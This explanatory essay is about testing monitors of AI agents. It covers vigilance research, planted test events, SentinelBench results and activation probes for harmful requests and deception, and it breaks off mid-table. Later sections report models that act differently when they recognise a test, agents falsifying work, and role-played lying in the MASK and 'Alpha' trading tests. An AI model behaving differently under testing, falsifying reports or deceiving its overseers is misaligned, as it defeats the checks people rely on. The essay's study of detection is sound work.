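Psychologists studied people who monitor machines long before there were AI agents. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals during long watches. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved one small step each second around a blank dial. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key.

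Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists now call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It didn't appear when observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

Mackworth's result is a reason not to make people watch an agent continuously, particularly one that mostly waits. It hardly applies to a peek, which lasts a minute or two at most.

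People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target learn to give up sooner. Airports face the same problem with weapons in luggage, which is one reason they add fake weapons to the images baggage screeners see.

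This effect probably applies to peeks too, because it depends on how often a look reveals something, not how long the look lasts. In the earlier calculation of how often to look, an agent failed once in 50 days and its user checked it every two days, so about one peek in 25 would reveal a new fault. If the user had a one-in-four chance of missing a visible fault at each peek, regardless of earlier misses, the average fault would go unnoticed for 1.67 days instead of one.

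Good automatic checks leave even fewer faults for a person to find. If heartbeats caught three quarters of the failures in that example, only one peek in a hundred would reveal a new one. The user would be better off overall but, with less reason to expect a fault, might look less carefully.

The comparison with Wolfe's experiment is limited because its participants searched picture after picture in one sitting. Someone who peeks every two days looks only about 15 times a month and may never develop the habit of giving up early. That person also has more time per look, and a plain line such as "Condition: the Manchester concert" is easier to find than a tool in a cluttered picture.

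Complacency affects whether people look at all. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

In one of the main experiments behind this conclusion, from 1993, participants controlled a simulated aircraft's course and fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Participants who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all its failures.

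A user who peeks doesn't have to divide their attention for hours. But they have to remember to look, and they are usually busy with something else, which is why they delegated the watch. After months without trouble, they may stop looking or glance only at the word "active". A calendar reminder can prompt them to open the display, but they may still not read it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about supervising industrial machinery, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. Operators also lose practice at the job they may suddenly have to take over. Bainbridge noted that an automatic alarm could watch for faults instead, but somebody would still have to notice when the alarm wasn't working.

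Loss of practice affects peeks as much as continuous watching. A fan who regularly visits the band's website learns where presales appear and roughly when they open. After a year of relying on an agent, the fan may have forgotten this and be worse at judging whether the agent's report of "not on sale yet" is plausible.

### What a human look can add

Only people can still check an agent's work against preferences they never stated. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

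An automatic check that compared the agent's work with the request would have found nothing wrong, because the request didn't mention where the family lived. It would also have missed the wrong city in the ticket example, which the user in Leeds would recognise at once.

Users need luck to look at the right moment, but a saved list of the agent's assumptions keeps its choices visible for as long as users need them. Participants in the second study praised such lists, and two used them to find errors.

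People's standards can also change once they see a result. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. Several others added to their orders after seeing the menu. A fan who sees resale tickets at £140 may likewise decide to accept the price after all. No test written in advance could have identified the right answer in these cases.

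An agent can notice something that a person would care about and ignore it. On one of Tang and colleagues' websites, the shop secretly added an extra item to the cart. An agent running on Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate but went to checkout anyway. Of the people who did the task alone, 70% avoided the trap.

A peek could therefore start with the agent's assumptions, such as "You want the Manchester concert" and "You are not in the fan club". The display could then show the latest screenshot with the question "Would you buy these tickets?" before revealing the agent's verdict.

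Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept a machine's answer, as a remedy for overreliance on agents. Nobody appears to have tested one on a monitoring agent. It would add perhaps ten seconds to each peek, which would hardly matter every two days but would soon become annoying every half hour.

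## Testing a detector with planted events

A user can open the agent's display to confirm that it has the right condition, that it read the right page at 14:00, and that tickets were not yet on sale. None of this shows what the agent would do if the page changed to "on sale now".

The user can test the detector by staging a sale. A planted event is a known target that someone puts in front of a detector to see whether it responds. Planted events are most useful when real targets are rare. With the reunion show, a year of ordinary use had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a hit, while a tester can plant an event in an afternoon.

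Even one test can be informative. In the earlier calculation, the agent had an 83% chance of working after a silent week. If it then catches a planted event, it must be working, because a broken agent catches none. A working agent misses one planted event in ten, so a miss lowers the chance to 33%.

### Smoke alarms, test viruses and safety valves

Pressing a smoke alarm's test button makes the alarm sound, but as the security company Webroot points out, this doesn't show how good the detector is.

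Antivirus software has a similar test. In the early 1990s, researchers made a harmless 68-character file that most antivirus programs treat as a virus. People use it to check that their software is switched on, and organisations use it to practise responding to an infection. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), from the institute that publishes the file, compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within another archive, so users can test how many layers of archive their scanner checks.

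Passing this test is weak evidence that a scanner can detect real viruses. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the standards body AMTSO, explains that a scanner recognises the file by its exact characters. Scanners find much of today's malware in other ways, such as by its behaviour, and the file doesn't test those methods.

In functional safety, the engineering of systems that prevent accidents, a proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden failures so that engineers can repair them. For example, a chemical plant might have a valve that closes when a tank gets too full. If the valve sticks, nobody may notice for years, because the tank rarely gets that full. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that proof tests sometimes miss failures.

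A few undiscoverable failures can account for most of the risk. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and engineers test the system every T years. The test reveals a share c of the failures, and the rest stay hidden until the engineers replace the system after L years. The probability that the system is broken at a random moment is roughly

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

With λ = 0.02, a yearly test and a 20-year life, a perfect test keeps this probability at 1%. If the test reveals only 90% of failures, the probability is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of that comes from the 10% of failures it misses. Testing more often would not reduce that part. Similarly, a user who tests only whether notifications reach their phone will never discover that the agent misreads the ticket page.

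### Fictional weapons in real baggage

Airports use planted events on a large scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. A screener who overlooks the item also gets a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005).

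Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 of these planted images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The machines added a fictional item to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. The screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, a lower hit rate than on the planted images.

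Screeners who did well on planted images also tended to do well in covert tests. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item, enough to raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%. Hit rates on planted images therefore helped to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstated how many real items the screeners would find.

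In the first half-year, a moderately reliable comparison of screeners required 93 planted images per screener. In the last half-year it required 189, probably because most screeners were by then finding nearly all the images, so their scores differed less.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a detector catches all n of the planted events in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability is only 5%:

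(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it.

| Planted events, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
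|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten successes out of ten still leave room for a high miss rate, because an agent that misses a quarter of all sales would get this result about 6% of the time. With 30 planted events, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5% if the agent catches them all and about 15% if it misses one. Fixing the agent and repeating only the failed test doesn't bring the bound back to 9.5%, because the other 29 results come from the old version.

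The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the agent's login expires every two weeks, and someone runs 30 tests in one afternoon while the login is valid. Those tests count as only one test of the login, and they can't show what happens when it expires. Spreading the tests over several weeks would give a better idea of how the agent performs in ordinary use.

The planted events also have to resemble the real ones. For example, half of all venues might write "on sale now" and the other half "book now", while the agent recognises only "on sale now". If every test page uses "on sale now", the agent can catch 300 planted sales out of 300. The formula then gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, but the true rate is 50%. A tester would learn more from 30 pages saved from past sales at different venues.

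### Tests in which nothing happens

An agent that sends an alert after every check would catch every planted event, so the tester also needs cases in which the target never appears and the agent should send no alert.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate, but a low rate per check can still mean many false alarms. If an agent raises no alarms in 300 tests without a target, its false alarm rate could be as high as 1% per check, which would mean about three false alarms in a week of half-hourly checks.

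In ordinary use, the agent checks the page many times when tickets aren't on sale, but the page usually hasn't changed since the last check. A near miss, such as a page that lists only resale tickets, is a harder test.

Threat image projection usually measures only hits and misses. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because the machines reported only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected. Many of those bags broke another rule, such as the limit on liquids, so rejecting them wasn't a mistake.

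### SentinelBench

SentinelBench, which Maldaner and colleagues published in June 2026, applies both kinds of test to monitoring agents. It contains 100 tasks on ten simulated websites, including an email service, a team chat program and a stock-trading site. Each site replays a script in which messages arrive, prices move and new posts appear. The target event occurs at a random moment in 80 of the tasks, by default within ten minutes, and never occurs in the other 20.

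An agent reports the event by opening a contact form. In 38 "passive" tasks, it only has to notice the event, and it succeeds if it opens the form at any time afterwards. In 42 "active" tasks, it also has to do something, such as open messages or buy shares, and the benchmark checks the site's database to see whether it did. In the 20 tasks with no target, the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the time runs out. Without these tasks, an agent could do well on passive tasks by always reporting an event just before the end.

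Maldaner and colleagues gave three models the same basic browser agent with one of two waiting tools. With sleep, the model looks at the page again after every pause and decides what to do next. With wait_for, software watches the page and calls the model only when something has changed. After each call that doesn't end the wait, the minimum gap before the next call doubles, from ten seconds up to a minute.

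OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most capable of the three models. GPT-4o is a much older OpenAI model, and Qwen 3.5 9B is small enough for the researchers to run themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and tool | All tasks | No target | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% |
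| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% |

GPT-4o with sleep completed every task that had no target, but so would an agent that never reported anything. It was a poor detector, scoring 53% on passive tasks and 14% on active ones.

Going by the percentages, GPT-5.4 completed five more no-target tasks and six more passive tasks with wait_for than with sleep, but four fewer active tasks. The wait_for tool watches only the open page, which may be a disadvantage when the evidence is inside an unopened message. The overall difference of seven tasks in a hundred could also be due to chance. The best result in the table for noticing events was 35 of 38 passive tasks, which is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 19%.

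Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the scripts down so that tasks could take up to 40 minutes, and tested GPT-5.4 again.

| GPT-5.4, tasks of up to 40 minutes | wait_for | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Highest cost of a task | $10.59 | $31.15 |
| Median delay before reporting an event | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

With sleep, GPT-5.4 cost almost ten times as much as with wait_for and completed 13 fewer tasks. In the ten-minute tests, the median costs were $0.23 with wait_for and $1.17 with sleep. The agents with sleep tended to pause for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so they ran up charges by rechecking pages that hadn't changed. At $4.65 for 40 minutes, a week's watch would cost more than $1,000.

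The two tools also led to different failures. Most failures with sleep occurred because the agent stopped before the event. With wait_for, the agent was slightly more likely to miss the event and keep waiting until time ran out. An agent that stops early sends a message, so the user would probably notice and could restart the watch, but an agent that misses the event sends nothing. The failures with wait_for may therefore be harder to discover, even though there are fewer of them.

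Maldaner and colleagues also compared the scores for absolute conditions, such as "100 likes", with those for relative ones, such as "100 more likes".

| Model and tool | Absolute conditions | Relative conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 64% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 48% | 28% |

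GPT-4o with wait_for and Qwen with either tool did worse on relative conditions, which required them to remember a starting point. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on these conditions, which surprised the researchers. The two groups of conditions contain different tasks, so these results don't show that rewording a condition would improve performance.

These scores seem high next to those on GAIA2, an earlier benchmark that includes time-dependent tasks. Maldaner and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed none of those tasks and that the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 8.5%. The models and tasks both differ, so the gap does not measure progress. SentinelBench is open source, so anyone can run newer models on its tasks.

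Maldaner and colleagues point out several limits of the benchmark. The timing of events is artificial, most conditions are objective, and the simulated websites have fewer features than real ones and may contain errors. Most events also leave a lasting trace, so an agent that looks late can still find them, whereas a short ticket sale may be over by then. The agent reports through a web form on the simulated site, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an alert would reach someone's phone.

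### A planted ticket sale

A test of the ticket agent should cover every step from reading the page to notifying the user's phone. The tester starts with a copy of the agent that has the same model, condition, tools and notification settings, because testing the real agent could end its watch for the real sale. The copy may have a fresh login when the real agent's has expired, so the user still needs to check the real agent's login.

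Next, the tester saves the venue's page with the Leeds concert marked "on sale soon". An agent waiting for tickets from the official seller would be right to reject the page at an unfamiliar address. The tester's software therefore supplies the saved page whenever this copy of the agent requests the venue's usual address, and nobody else sees the false announcement.

The test must not lead to a real purchase. The copy has no payment details and isn't signed in to any ticket seller. The tester's software blocks it from every website except the test page, where the "buy" button leads to an empty page. These limits should apply even if the user asked the agent only to report the sale, because an agent might misunderstand and try to buy a ticket.

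The agent checks the page at 13:00 and 13:30 and should stay silent both times. At 13:40 the tester changes "on sale soon" to "on sale now". The test starts with the earlier version because wait_for looks for changes. If the page already said "on sale now" when the agent called the tool, the tool would find nothing new, and the test would not resemble a sale that opens during a watch.

| Stage | Time | Evidence |
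|---|---|---|
| The page changes | 13:40 | The tester's note |
| The agent loads it | 14:00 | The tester's log of page requests |
| The agent decides that the condition is met | 14:01 | The trace, with a screenshot beside the verdict |
| The agent sends an alert | 14:01 | The notification service's log |
| The alert arrives | 14:02 | The user's locked phone |

If no alert has arrived by 14:15, the tester can find the fault by looking for the last stage that left a record. For example, if the agent loaded the page at 14:00 but didn't judge the condition to be met, it misread the page. The user might mistake the test alert for a real one and rush to buy tickets, so the notification service should add the word "test" to the agent's message after the agent has written it. If the word were on the page, the agent would see it too.

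The tester can then repeat the run with the contrasting pages described earlier. At SentinelBench's median costs for the longer tasks, 30 runs would cost about $14 with wait_for and $140 with sleep. The totals could be higher, since a few runs cost far more than the median. Having the agent check every minute would make the tests quicker, but it could hide faults that appear only during long waits. GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks with both tools when the tasks took longer.

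Most users can't set up a test page, but they can test the agent on a real website with an event whose time they already know. Venues often announce when tickets will go on sale. If tickets for another concert go on sale at 10:00 on Friday, the user can ask the same product to report that sale, without telling it the time, and see whether an alert arrives. Someone who uses an agent to monitor their inbox can send themselves a suitable email from another account.

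### When planted events are too easy

A tester may plant events that are easier to detect than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the fictional item seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere nobody would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

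Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted items, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overestimates the share of real threats the screeners would find. Detection can depend heavily on how difficult the test is. In Buser and colleagues' covert tests, the odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the hardest group of tests as in the easiest.

A test that is too easy to measure a detector's true miss rate can still show that the detector has got worse, for example if an agent that used to catch 29 out of 30 planted sales now catches 20. To estimate the miss rate, the tester needs harder cases, such as pages from real sales that an agent has missed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A ticket agent that catches every planted sale likewise needs harder pages before its user can learn much from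 another test.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also found that realism depended on where the machine put the item. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the item lay among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Similarly, a person testing a ticket agent could change one line of a real page rather than build a simple page around the words "tickets on sale".

### When the detector recognises the test

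A detector may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Antivirus programs are designed to recognise the EICAR file as a test file, and according to AMTSO, they rarely respond to it exactly as they do to real malware. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that airport screeners could learn to look for flaws in the planted images instead of for weapons.

A language model could identify a planted sale as fake from an invented band name or a strange web address. It might then send no alert, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it misses real sales. The model might also examine a suspected test page more carefully than usual, so the test would overstate its usual performance.

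The tester can reduce this risk by using the venue's real page and address and by changing the page at an unpredictable time. The tester can also check the agent's reasoning text for any mention of a test, but that text is only the model's own account, so finding no mention doesn't prove that the agent was fooled. A sale that the venue has announced is better evidence, because the agent can't tell that it's being used as a test. If the agent catches planted sales but misses announced ones, the planted sales were probably a poor imitation.

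Treating tests specially can create a weakness. The computer worm Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the same characters as the EICAR file, and when it first appeared, many antivirus programs identified it as the harmless test. EICAR and the antivirus companies later agreed on a stricter definition, which allows only a limited amount of blank space after the 68 characters. For a ticket agent, silencing every alert that contains the word "test" would be risky, because the user in Leeds might also want tickets for a Test match at Headingley.

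### When something changes after the test

A test shows only how the agent worked at the time. The venue may redesign its page the next day, or the company that runs the agent may replace the model. In the earlier example, an agent failed once in 50 days on average. If a test shows that it works today, the chance that it will still be working is 96% after two days, but only e^(−0.6), or 55%, after 30 days.

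The user therefore has to repeat the test, both after known changes and at regular intervals. The formula for spacing looks can also be used to space these tests. Regular tests matter because a user may not find out that a company has changed its model. With a saved set of test pages, the user can easily run the same tests on the old and new versions. When the venue redesigns its website, however, the user has to save new pages, because the old ones no longer resemble the live site.

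Repeating the same tests can also make a detector look better than it is. The hit rate on planted images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, and they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them every year. An agent that remembers earlier runs might also recognise old test pages, so the tester should start each run with a copy that has no memory of them. If developers adjust the agent until it passes a particular set of pages, clearing its memory isn't enough. They also need to set aside some pages that they never use for adjustments.

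## Checking detectors that sit inside an AI model

A planted sale shows whether an agent reports the event, but not what happened inside the model when it read the page. Developers can record a model's internal numbers as it works and build a detector that reads them. Google and Anthropic use such detectors to screen requests to their models. Researchers hope that other detectors could reveal when a model reports something it treats as false.

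### From activations to an alarm

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations, and they form a vector, h.

A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations to detect a property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

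p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a probe should signal when the model is reading about an open ticket sale, and h has only two entries. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a page with h = (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A page with h = (0.2, 0.8) gives a total of −1.4 and a score of 0.20.

The weights come from training. People collect pages with and without an open sale, run the model on them and save the activations. They label each page y = 1 for a sale or y = 0 for no sale, and a program adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

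−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A score of 0.82 adds 0.20 to this loss if the page shows a sale and 1.70 if it doesn't, so training pushes the scores towards the labels.

The developers then choose a threshold, and the probe raises an alert whenever the score exceeds it. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Some probes can rank inputs before they have a usable threshold. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe scored vulnerable code above its repaired version in 61–67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but nobody has yet found a threshold for counting code as vulnerable.

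People also find detectors that a model developed by itself. A network that learns to classify photographs may end up with a neuron, a single unit, that responds to dogs. Nobody chose what this neuron would detect, so calling it a "dog detector" is a hypothesis. People do choose a probe's target when they label the examples, but the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the target, and the model may not use the information that the probe reads.

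### What "this neuron detects curves" means

Someone who calls a neuron a curve detector usually makes three claims at once, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | How it could be false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to curves | It responds only to some kinds of curve | Show it varied curves, including artificial ones that differ in one feature |
| It stays silent otherwise | It also responds, perhaps weakly, to something else | Sample inputs from the whole range of activations |
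| The model uses its signal | The signal has no effect on the output | Change the activation and see whether the output changes |

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the first two tests in unusual detail on ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a different orientation.

The researchers first generated images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. They got curves every time, even when they pushed the method to produce varied images. But a neuron that responds to curves when most active could respond to something else when less active. So for one neuron, they sampled photographs from every level of activation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, by whether they contained a curve at the right orientation. The photographs that activated the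 neuron most strongly contained clear curves.

Cammarata had labelled many of the photographs that activated the neuron "unrelated". When the researchers traced which parts of these images had caused the response, they often found faint curves that he had missed. Some apparent false alarms were therefore human errors. However, someone who searches every apparent false alarm for a curve will probably find a few by chance, so a fair comparison would require searching the other photographs equally hard.

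The neuron's misses are harder to explain. It was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and it seemed to respond weakly or not at all to most of the curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They also weighted each case by the strength of the activation, reasoning that stronger activations affect the network more. Even by that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of what the neuron responded to.

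Artificial drawings gave clearer results, with some simple curves producing activations 24 standard deviations above the average. To check whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the detector, the researchers drew angles and then gradually rounded the corners. The angles produced a weaker response, which grew as they became more like curves. But the detector was fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

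*Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up, describes hand-built neurons that respond to curves in much the same way as the learned ones. This similarity is good evidence of how the learned neurons calculate their response, but it doesn't show whether later layers depend on that response. Researchers could test this by silencing the learned neurons and checking whether the network classifies photographs differently.

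Other neurons did not detect what they first seemed to. One in the next layer looked like a curve detector until Cammarata and colleagues saw that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one. They often respond at the edges of objects, but they also respond to this change in pattern where there is no edge.

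### Convincing results that mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious pattern, but a different set of texts could show a different pattern for the same neuron. For example, a neuron's top sentences might all announce ticket sales in a collection from concert venues, but all advertise cheap sofas in one from furniture shops. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections. They advise researchers to use several datasets.

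A trained probe can mislead people in another way, because it may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, to use an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). To build a control task, the tester gives every word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model had no reason to encode random labels, so any success must come from the probe. Hewitt and Liang define

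selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only five percentage points. In one set of experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Later researchers agreed that a control was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task rewards pure memorising because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its result on the real task, although other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)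 proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, which takes into account the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

A control task can't show whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up. But the researchers couldn't correct these answers in any of the seven models by changing the activations. Perhaps the models don't use what the probes detected, or perhaps the changes were the wrong size or in the wrong place.

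Even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions create illusions, for instance by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that their definition of an illusion also rules out reasonable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method.

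An alarm can work without passing this test. Smoke is a good sign of fire even though it doesn't keep the fire burning. The risk is that a by-product can disappear while the target remains, as when a fire burns without smoke.

### Probes in commercial models

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations that the model already calculates.

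Their main difficulty was handling long prompts. A common design scores every token and averages the scores. If an attack's 100 tokens each score 10 points above normal, they raise the average of a 200-token prompt by 5 points, but that of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but a long prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. The probe the researchers chose calculates a weighted average of the scores in a sliding ten-token window and uses the highest average.

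| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

All three probes were trained only on shorter texts. A tester who tried the averaging probe only on short attacks would not have learned that it misses nearly every attack in a long prompt.

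Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare. They also tried passing uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens every exchange with its model Claude and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, using about 1% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

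### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a small false alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check the alarms. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 contains the target, and a probe detects 95% of targets with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million exchanges, the results would be:

| | Exchanges | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | 100 | 95 |
| Target absent | 999,900 | 9,999 |

There are about 105 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being right. If r is the share of exchanges with a target, h the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms for each true one is

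f(1 − r) / (hr)

Perfect detection would reduce this number only from 105 to 100. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce it to about one, but by the 3/n shortcut, confirming that rate takes about 30,000 harmless exchanges without an alarm.

Test sets often hide this problem because half of their examples contain the target. On such a set, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

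Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random non-target. AUROC doesn't depend on how common targets are, but it can be high even when the probe misses many targets at a low false alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect agents falsifying their work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected only 56.8% of the falsified runs. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 18.9%.

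That probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not signs that appeared only in Gemini's own activations.

### Why deception is hard to label

A tester who changes a page from "on sale soon" to "on sale now" knows that the page shows a sale. Creating an example of deception and being sure that its label is correct is much harder. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider this difficulty the main obstacle to progress in detecting strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something.

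Their argument is that a fair test needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Those labels depend on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and current tests seldom establish either. Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which a label can go wrong:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without intending to. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of misleading her.
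- The model may be playing a role. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered like a novelist, describing its rigid posture and steady voice between the lies.
- The prompt may have changed the model's belief. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to treat the claim as true, repeating it wasn't a lie.

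Suppose a test contains 100 examples labelled as deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are genuine. A probe that detects all the role-play and none of the genuine deception would score 90%.

The best-known probes for strategic deception come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) explains how they built one. They asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted its activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". The difference gave a direction, and they scored each token of a response by how far its activations pointed along that direction. They treated the "No" end as the sign of deception because that worked in their experiments, although the words suggest the reverse.

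In one of their tests, the model plays a stock-trading bot called Alpha, which trades on inside information and then has to answer its boss's questions. Smith and colleagues point out that the model might be following an instruction to play Alpha, in which case it isn't trying to deceive the real user.

They consider five ways around the shortage of labels and think that all of them help but none is enough:

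| Workaround | Why it helps | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
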